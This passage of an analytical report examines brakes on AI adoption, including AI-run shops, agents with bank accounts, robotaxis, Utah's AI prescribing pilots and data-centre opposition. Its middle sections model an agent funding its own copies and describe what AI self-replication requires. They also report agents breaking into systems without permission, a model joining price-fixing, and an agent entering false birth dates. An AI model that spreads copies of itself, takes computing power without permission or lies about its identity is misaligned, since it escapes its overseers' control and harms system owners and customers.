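Astra came first because it spent little on advertising, and it turned away the few customers who appeared. Fable may have come closest to running a viable business. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, it would have made about 26 sales instead of 11. If the extra orders had cost nothing to deliver, their revenue would have covered all but about $70 of its total loss.

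The calculation leaves out the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs didn't publish. That cost could be large, since Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of computing in total, or $133 per agent per day. On the other hand, 77 hours is a short trial, and many businesses founded by people also lose money in their first three days.

Longer trials have not gone much better. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes a shop whose AI manager had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. By September, the shop was losing money fast, according to a report relayed by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An AI-run café in Stockholm makes fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that on many days running the model costs at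 least as much as the café takes in.

These businesses did show that an AI agent without a body can hire people to do physical work. When the café needed a barista, the AI manager advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). The agent still has to pay the people it hires, though, and a café that sells fewer than ten items a day can't cover a barista's wages.

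### Agents with bank accounts

Holding money has been easier for agents than earning it. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper couldn't make payments in December 2025, but less than a year later every business in Andon Labs' test had an American bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. Bottleneck Labs gave its agents similar accounts.

In both cases, people had set up the accounts before the agents started work. Agents had more trouble when they had to identify themselves to a website. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to, and Faisal quotes it calling a false date "a false statement about identity". Astra wouldn't accept a website's terms of service on behalf of a business, and it asked for human help 21 times.

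An agent may therefore need a person or a registered company behind it unless it lies, and lying puts its accounts at risk. Email providers had already blocked some of the agents in Bottleneck Labs' test for sending too many messages. A bank or payment company could similarly block an agent's access to its money. These experiments show that agents can operate accounts that somebody provides, but they don't show how common this is outside research.

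### An agent that pays for its own copies

Suppose an agent became good enough at business to earn $30 a day after paying for materials and advertising, and the computers it runs on cost $24 a day. It would save $6 a day. If setting up a second copy cost $600, the agent could afford one after 100 days.

If each copy does equally well and also saves for a copy of its own, the number doubles every 100 days. There would be 8 copies after 300 days and 1,024 after 1,000 days. The number would grow exponentially even though nobody had decided to adopt the agent. Its customers bought translations or funeral programmes, and they may not know that an AI system made them.

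The Bass model's p and q therefore don't apply, and the growth rate depends on the agent's profit and the price of a copy. Small changes in income have a large effect on growth because the profit is a small difference between income and costs. If income falls by 10%, from $30 to $27 a day, the agent saves only $3 a day and needs 200 days to fund a copy, while a 20% fall stops growth because the agent saves nothing.

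Lower running costs have the opposite effect. If the agent cost $12 a day to run, it would save $18 a day and could fund a copy in just over 33 days. The price of running a model of fixed ability has been falling quickly, so an agent that can't support itself this year might be able to later, even if it gets no better at business. However, its competitors' costs would fall too, and they would probably cut their prices.

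The high return on such an agent is another reason to doubt that it would spread mainly by funding itself. A $600 copy that makes $6 a day returns $2,190 a year, or 365% of its cost. Anyone who knew about the agent would want to buy copies immediately instead of waiting for it to save up, so people would fill the market first through ordinary investment. Self-funding would matter more if people were unwilling to pay for copies, for example because the agent earned its money dishonestly or its owner had tried to shut it down.

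### Competition between copies

Copies of the same agent have the same skills, so they tend to sell the same things to the same customers. Suppose customers spend $2,400 a day on the work these agents do, and each agent can do at most $30 worth a day. Up to 80 copies can work at full capacity, but if there are more than 80, they have to share the same $2,400.

| Number of copies | Daily income per copy | Daily saving per copy | Days for each to fund another |
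| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 or fewer | $30.00 | $6.00 | 100 |
| 90 | $26.67 | $2.67 | 225 |
| 96 | $25.00 | $1.00 | 600 |
| 100 | $24.00 | $0 | Never |

The number of copies would follow something like an S-curve and level off at 100, the $2,400 customers spend divided by the $24 each copy costs to run. A forecaster could still call this number M, but it would measure how much work customers will buy from such agents rather than how many people want to use AI. M would rise if the agents learned to do other kinds of work or became cheaper to run.

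Price cuts could stop the growth sooner, because the copies might bid against each other until they barely covered their costs. Andon Labs has tested such competition by having three different models run vending machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol finished with $10,530, 27% less than it had averaged alone. Grok 4.7 made 25% less and Claude Opus 5.5 made 12% less. In the example above, a fall of 20% is enough to end growth. Identical copies might compete even harder, since none would have a product or strategy the others lacked.

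Agents might also agree not to compete. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing arrangement in all six of its competitive games, although Opus 5.5 considered the idea about thirty times and always rejected it. A cartel would protect each copy's income, but customers would buy less work at the higher prices, so the existing copies might get richer without there being enough demand to support many more.

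### Tests of self-replication

Even a profitable agent would need more than money to copy itself. It would have to obtain the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces), rent or take over suitable computers, start the copy and keep it running. An agent built on a model that anyone can download already has access to the weights. An agent that depends on a company's private model can pay the company to run more instances, but the company can close its account.

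The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself, including obtaining computing power independently. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for the five best-performing models in the third quarter of 2025 and shows that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled and simplified settings. Researchers ask the models to perform these tasks, so a high score wouldn't show that a model would try to copy itself in ordinary use.

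Those results are now probably a poor guide to what models can do. At the time, AISI found that models completed hour-long software tasks a little over 40% of the time. METR's more recent tests put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Renting a server and installing software on it are such tasks, so current models would probably do considerably better on those parts of the benchmark. Models still seem to struggle to earn the money honestly. All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' test, which used some of the newest models available, made a loss.

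An agent wouldn't have to earn money if it could take computing power without paying. OpenAI and METR reported in 2026 that agents in a security evaluation had broken into another company's systems and run commands on OpenAI's research computers without permission.

Such incidents show that agents sometimes use resources without permission when those resources might help them with a task. An agent that used stolen computing power would also escape the limits in the example above, because it could keep running even if the price of its work didn't cover the cost of its computers. Its spread, like that of a computer worm, would depend on how quickly security teams removed it.

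The incidents don't show that AI systems are spreading by themselves. METR thought the agents had broken in mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, so they took resources for a task rather than to establish lasting copies. To show unsanctioned spread, investigators would have to find unauthorised copies that were still running after the original task had ended and were gaining computing power faster than people could shut them down.

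## Checking the historical brakes one by one

AI agents that can't yet support themselves still need people and organisations to adopt them. Their spread therefore depends on diffusion brakes, meaning anything that delays adoption after a technology works. Better AI could plausibly weaken some of these brakes, such as ignorance and habit, but it is less obvious how it would help with a shortage of electrical transformers or a hostile town council. Almost any barrier looks removable in theory, so it is reasonable to call a brake weakened only if the delay it causes has shortened somewhere in practice.

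### Users' learning

People are slow to adopt a technology when they first have to find out what it does and whether it suits them. For Iowa farmers in the 1930s, each test of hybrid corn took a growing season.

A person can test a chatbot in a minute and ask it for instructions. Sellers can also remove steps that users would otherwise have to learn, as OpenAI did when GPT-5 began choosing a "thinking" model automatically. Patients seem to need little practice with Doctronic, an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people return almost immediately to renew a second drug. His claim is plausible for a service that mostly asks questions, though he has a product to promote.

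AI has weakened this brake but not removed it, because learning which work to hand over and when to distrust the result takes longer than starting to use AI. The programmers in METR's first trial used AI for weeks and still misjudged whether it was saving them time. What people learn can also go out of date when a new model arrives a few months later. In the slides cited earlier, Narayanan says that adoption "happens at human speed". That seems too strong for starting to use AI, but about right for learning to use it well.

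### Organisational redesign

Firms often have to reorganize their work before they benefit from a new technology, as factory owners did over the four decades after the first power stations opened in the 1880s. AI agents can do part of the reorganizing, though the clearest results so far come from software teams.

A company can avoid having to redesign an existing organisation by building a new one. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, mostly runs its own taxi service, so it didn't have to persuade taxi companies to reorganise around its cars. Doctronic has its own physicians, so a patient can renew a prescription without the patient's usual clinic changing anything. But both companies needed a government's permission to start.

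Established firms still seem to need a lot of help, judging by the engineers AI companies are hiring to install their products. This brake looks unchanged in most firms, though it has weakened in software.

### Regulation and liability

Rules delay adoption when a law written for people or older machines forbids what a new machine does, or when nobody knows who would be liable for its mistakes. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, but Parliament didn't free light vehicles from the main restrictions until 1896.

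AI can help a company write an application for regulatory permission, monitor every case and report problems to the regulator, but it can't grant the permission. Utah has been unusually willing to grant it. Since 2024, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to waive specific state rules for a limited time while a company tests an AI product.

Doctronic was the first to use this arrangement for prescriptions. Its system can renew 191 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, but it can't start a new drug or handle controlled substances. In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla's system can choose only from approved treatments for the skin and doesn't treat severe acne. The pilot lasts a year and loosens supervision in three stages.

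The last column of the table gives the highest rate of serious errors that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with seeing none. It is calculated assuming one prescription per patient.

| Stage of the Nolla pilot | What the physician does | Error rate that a perfect record could still hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes out | About 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions every day, after the system has issued them | About 0.6% |
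| Later patients | Reviews a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

An undetected error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for an acne cream, but not for a blood thinner. The same three stages would need thousands of patients for a riskier drug, so Utah's approach doesn't show that regulators can approve every kind of medical AI this quickly.

Moving between the stages can also take longer than the plan suggests. Seven months after it began, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician approves every renewal. The early results help explain the caution. The system recommended renewing 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review each case agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. These were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent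 review.

If those rates continued without supervision, a physician would still handle 28 of every 100 requests. Relaxing the system enough to approve the 9 or so requests it refers unnecessarily would leave about 19. So even a successful third phase would save most, but not all, of the work of renewing prescriptions.

The pilot also met opposition from the profession. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it immediately. The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), physicians were still checking every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. The board has only an advisory role, whereas a profession with a veto might have stopped the pilot.

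The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges that after about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, but there was no robust evidence of benefits either. The office expects companies to publish the results that justified each move to a new phase. They should also compare how often physicians disagree with the AI and how often physicians disagree with each other, because a 9% disagreement rate with the AI would be unremarkable if two physicians disagreed just as often.

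Utah's waivers are also limited by law, because a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, according to Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the refill programme. A company relying on that signal would be in trouble if the agency changed its mind. Liability is also unsettled. Slides by Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, list it among the policy questions that people in health care wanted the state to examine, along with payment and the rules against practising medicine without a licence.

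Officials have therefore relaxed regulation in a few places. AI contributed by being good enough for them to consider doing so. If other states copy Utah, approvals could speed up a great deal, but forecasters should attribute that to a policy choice that a later government could reverse.

### Trials and real-world experiments

Some systems can improve only through use but are dangerous to use before they have improved. Self-driving cars are the standard example. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

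Narayanan and Kapoor compare the development of self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Both systems learned in a loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. But a crash can kill someone, unlike a lost game of chess, so each round of driving could be only a little more ambitious than the last. They estimate that this gradual process took more than two decades. They expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials and economic policies.

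The AI Futures Project blames the delay on inefficient learning, since some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The group applies the same argument to social knowledge, suggesting that a system that learned efficiently enough might get useful information from ChatGPT's few hundred million daily conversations without running any experiments.

Faster learning, however, wouldn't reduce the amount of evidence a regulator needs, which is large for driving. American drivers kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a driverless car does better, a regulator would need about 250 million miles without a death, unless it accepted indirect evidence such as simulations or minor collisions.

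Examiners license teenagers after a short test, rather than 250 million miles of driving, because they have long experience of how people who pass it go on to drive. A software fault may also affect every car in a fleet, unlike one teenager's bad habit. Regulators might come to trust a shorter test for AI drivers as they gain experience with them, but they would have to know that a new version behaved like the earlier ones.

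Waymo can now gather the evidence quickly. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo drives 50 million autonomous miles a quarter. At that rate, it covers 250 million miles in about 15 months. A rival with a tenth as many cars would need more than twelve years. In this case, adoption has weakened the brake, because each additional car shortens the next test.

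The service has also spread to more places. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities in September. Bloomberg's estimates, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars in the ten largest fleets, a third of them in San Francisco. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service area within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

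California publishes the most detailed figures. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. The average Bass imitation coefficient would produce roughly the same growth rate early in a product's spread, so robotaxis in California are spreading about as fast as an ordinary successful product.

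Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's 200 million is still only about one mile in every 16,000. If Waymo's mileage grew by 50% a year, it would reach a tenth of American driving in about 18 years. If it doubled every year, as it nearly did in California, that would take just under 11 years.

Growth has also been uneven. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026, and rides in California fell. They recovered in September, after freeway driving had resumed. The rate of reported collisions fell over the summer to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data. But remote staff helped the cars almost 162,000 times in the third quarter, as often per mile as in the previous quarter, so the cars hadn't yet become less dependent on people.

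By then, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, up from 41% in the second quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, although some of the empty driving could be preparation for new areas. In August, California had approved an expansion from the five counties in Waymo's previous filing to 18. If the fleet has outgrown demand, the main limit on robotaxis in California is shifting from permission to the number of people who want a ride.

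People may also judge a machine more harshly than a human driver. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes a power cut during which some Waymo cars stopped. Nobody was hurt, but the incident attracted bad publicity, even though the company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 intersections with the traffic lights out. A regulator who responds to such publicity may demand more evidence than is statistically necessary.

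Overall, the need for real-world trials has weakened. Driverless car fleets are now large enough to test quickly, and future systems may learn from less experience. Drug trials have changed much less, as have other tests in which researchers have to wait for a body or an economy to respond.

### Physical construction

A technology that works and is popular can still spread slowly if the infrastructure it runs on hasn't been built. In 1935, half a century after the first commercial power stations, power lines reached only about one American farm in ten. Connecting about nine in ten took until the early 1950s and required large federal loans. The delay came from a lack of poles and wire, not from any need for farmers to learn about electric light.

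AI also faces this problem because it runs in data centres, even though people can download software immediately. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) puts data centres' electricity consumption at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that this would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The agency said that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were limiting growth. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data centres than the local grids can support, and they won't build all of them.

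Growth from 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours in five years is about 16% a year, while Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in one year. Comparing the two exaggerates how much electricity limits adoption, because the cost of running a model of fixed ability has been falling many times faster than electricity supply has been growing. Power shortages therefore probably won't stop people from using something like today's chatbots. They are more likely to delay the largest new models and uses that need agents to run all day.

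Memory chips are also scarce. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) describes a forecast by the market researcher IDC. AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and computers to fall by about 14%. It expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

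Many people in poorer countries can reach AI only through a cheap phone. If IDC is right, demand for AI in data centres will make it harder for some of them to start using AI, which could widen the gap between countries in the Anthropic data. A global average adoption curve would not show this because heavier use in rich countries could easily offset it.

AI might eventually ease the shortages by designing chips that need less memory, planning grids more efficiently or completing permit applications sooner, and some of this is probably happening already. But the shortages have grown while AI has been improving, and better chip designs still need factories to produce them. Construction is a stronger brake than it was a few years ago, when data centres bought too little to cause such shortages themselves.

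### Public opposition

Opponents of a technology can delay it even after its owners have built and paid for it. Construction of the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island lasted from 1973 to 1984. The county government had decided in 1983 that people couldn't safely evacuate the area in an accident, and it refused to take part in an emergency plan. The plant had never sold power commercially when its owner agreed to close it in 1989.

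Data centres now face similar local resistance. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed the data centres and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures.

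Opponents of data centers mentioned utility bills, water and air pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists a wish for local control. None of these is an objection to using AI. Some of the same voters presumably use a chatbot at work, so surveys of AI users would predict this opposition poorly.

Places where people are already angry are more likely to hold a vote, so the results don't measure national opinion. A company that one town rejects can also try another, though the search takes time. State governments could do more to slow construction. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses on new data centres, and that the incoming governor of Texas wanted a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. Politicians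 often do less in office than they promised, but Texas and Georgia are two of the main places where companies want to build.

So far, the industry's spending hasn't overcome public opposition, which has strengthened. A network of political groups with AI-industry donors spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona but, by Ruddock's account, achieved little. Persuasion by AI might work better, but it would have to overcome a rise in people's electricity bills. The industry could address that complaint directly by paying for the extra power or building where power is plentiful.

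### When growth tightens a brake

The two brakes that have strengthened did so because AI grew. People started voting against data centres only after companies had built many of them, and memory became scarce because AI companies bought so much. Growth therefore slows further adoption as well as speeding it up through the feedback between users, revenue and better models.

The effort term in the generalised Bass model can represent both. Earlier, x = 1 + kF described effort that grows with adoption, where F is the share of eventual adopters who have joined. For a brake that tightens with adoption, the sign changes:

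x = 1 − kF

If k is 0.5, resistance and shortages have halved the adoption rate by the time everyone has joined. The illustrative figures below use the average values of p and q.

| Assumption | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tightening (k = 0) | 2.3 | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| Brakes tighten as adoption grows (k = 0.5) | 2.3 | 7.3 | 15.6 |

The first 10% of adopters arrive at almost the same time in both cases. The slower case reaches 50% less than a year after the faster one, but reaches 90% almost four years after it. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the early data would miss almost all of this effect and be puzzled by the slow finish.

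Actual brakes may be less smooth. A grid can absorb new demand only until its spare capacity runs out, and a state can go from welcoming data centres to banning them in one legislative session. But shortages raise prices, which gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories, so a memory shortage should ease after some years. A constitutional amendment or a town charter could stay in force much longer.

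### Brakes built on purpose

Some people want a brake that earlier technologies rarely had, one that slows development before any particular product has caused harm. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, which is less than asking for an immediate halt.

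Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants laws that would require the leading laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

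The waiting period would matter more as research sped up. Suppose a laboratory produces a much stronger model every six months and immediately puts it to work on the next. A wait of two and a half months stretches the cycle to eight and a half, so the laboratory makes about 1.4 models a year instead of 2. If AI had already cut the cycle to two months, the same wait would more than double it, reducing output from 6 models a year to fewer than 3. These figures overstate the loss because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

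As described, the rule restricts what a new model does inside the laboratory but doesn't stop customers from using it. It could therefore slow the improvement of AI without slowing the adoption of existing models, in which case hospitals and firms would fall behind the newest models a little less quickly.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that big companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. The objection is fair for compulsory assessments and resident evaluators, which cost a small laboratory proportionally more. It applies less to the waiting period, which would most set back the laboratory with the strongest model.

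Narayanan and Kapoor object on different grounds. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that drastic measures to prevent loss of control of superintelligent AI would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They prefer policies that help society cope with a range of outcomes. A 60-day wait is hardly drastic, but a power to block training could be, depending on how often a government used it.

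A national rule also wouldn't bind laboratories in other countries, which is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort. If American companies waited and others didn't, the leaders would lose some of their advantage and might then lobby to end the rule. Enforcement would require a way to tell whether a laboratory was using a new model in its research, which is much harder to observe than a product launch.

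Companies' actual commitments are milder. In September 2026, several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government will set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January.

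An auditor might find a problem that delays a release, but because the accord is voluntary, nobody outside the company can require the delay. Critics can reasonably say that the accord lets companies look restrained while giving up little. Its defenders can answer that the government needs auditors and standards in place before it could enforce a stricter rule. Deliberate pacing is a stronger brake than it was a year ago, though almost all of the increase so far consists of written commitments rather than changes in practice.

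### The verdicts

The last column gives an observation that would justify changing each verdict.

| Brake | Verdict | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users' learning | Weakened | Removed, if people in the same job soon used AI about equally well |
| Organisational redesign | Unchanged in most firms, weakened in software | Weakened generally, if human hours per installation fell sharply |
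| Regulation and liability | Weakened in a few places, by officials | Unchanged, if federal regulators ended Utah's pilots |
| Trials and real-world experiments | Weakened for driving, mostly unchanged for medicine | Weakened generally, if regulators accepted much smaller trials |
| Physical construction | Strengthened | Unchanged, if memory prices and waits for grid connections returned to earlier levels |
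| Public opposition | Strengthened | Unchanged, if towns began to welcome data centres in return for lower bills |
| Deliberate pacing | Strengthened, mostly on paper | Strengthened in practice, if a law let officials delay a training run |

None of the brakes has disappeared completely, and the weakened ones matter more in some industries than in others. A forecast for the whole economy averages across industries, so it can easily be wrong about every one of them.

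### A software firm and a hospital

Two examples show how the verdicts combine. A software firm wants agents to build and maintain most of its product, and a hospital wants AI to diagnose patients and prescribe for them, with physicians checking only a sample. The years below are **illustrative guesses**. The "before" columns assume AI does none of the work of adoption, and the "now" columns apply the verdicts above.

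| Step | Software firm, before | Software firm, now | Hospital, before | Hospital, now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff learn to use the system | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Managers redesign the work | 3 | 1.25 | 3 | 2 |
| Regulators, insurers and lawyers agree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Trials show that it is safe enough | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 2 |
| Equipment and computing power arrive | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
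| Opponents accept it or lose | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total years** | **5** | **2.5** | **11** | **8.5** |

The software firm and the hospital each save two and a half years, which halves the firm's delay but cuts the hospital's by less than a quarter. Some steps would overlap in practice, so both totals are probably too high. The hospital's redesign is shorter than before because agents can connect records and draft procedures, though the typical hospital has not yet seen much benefit. Opposition takes longer because physicians may object, as Utah's licensing board did.

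If better agents halved the remaining time for learning and redesign, they would cut the software firm's remaining delay by 30% and the hospital's by about 15%. If governments halved the time for approval and trials, the software firm's delay would fall by 15% and the hospital's by about 26%. New models therefore matter most when forecasting AI adoption in software, while regulators matter more in hospitals.

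The hospital's total applies only to AI prescribing. Boyd's slides list note-taking during appointments and help with paperwork among the benefits already available to clinicians. These uses don't require a new right to prescribe or a long trial, and a physician can read the note before signing it. A hospital could adopt them about as quickly as the software firm adopts its agents, even while its plan for AI prescribing awaits approval.
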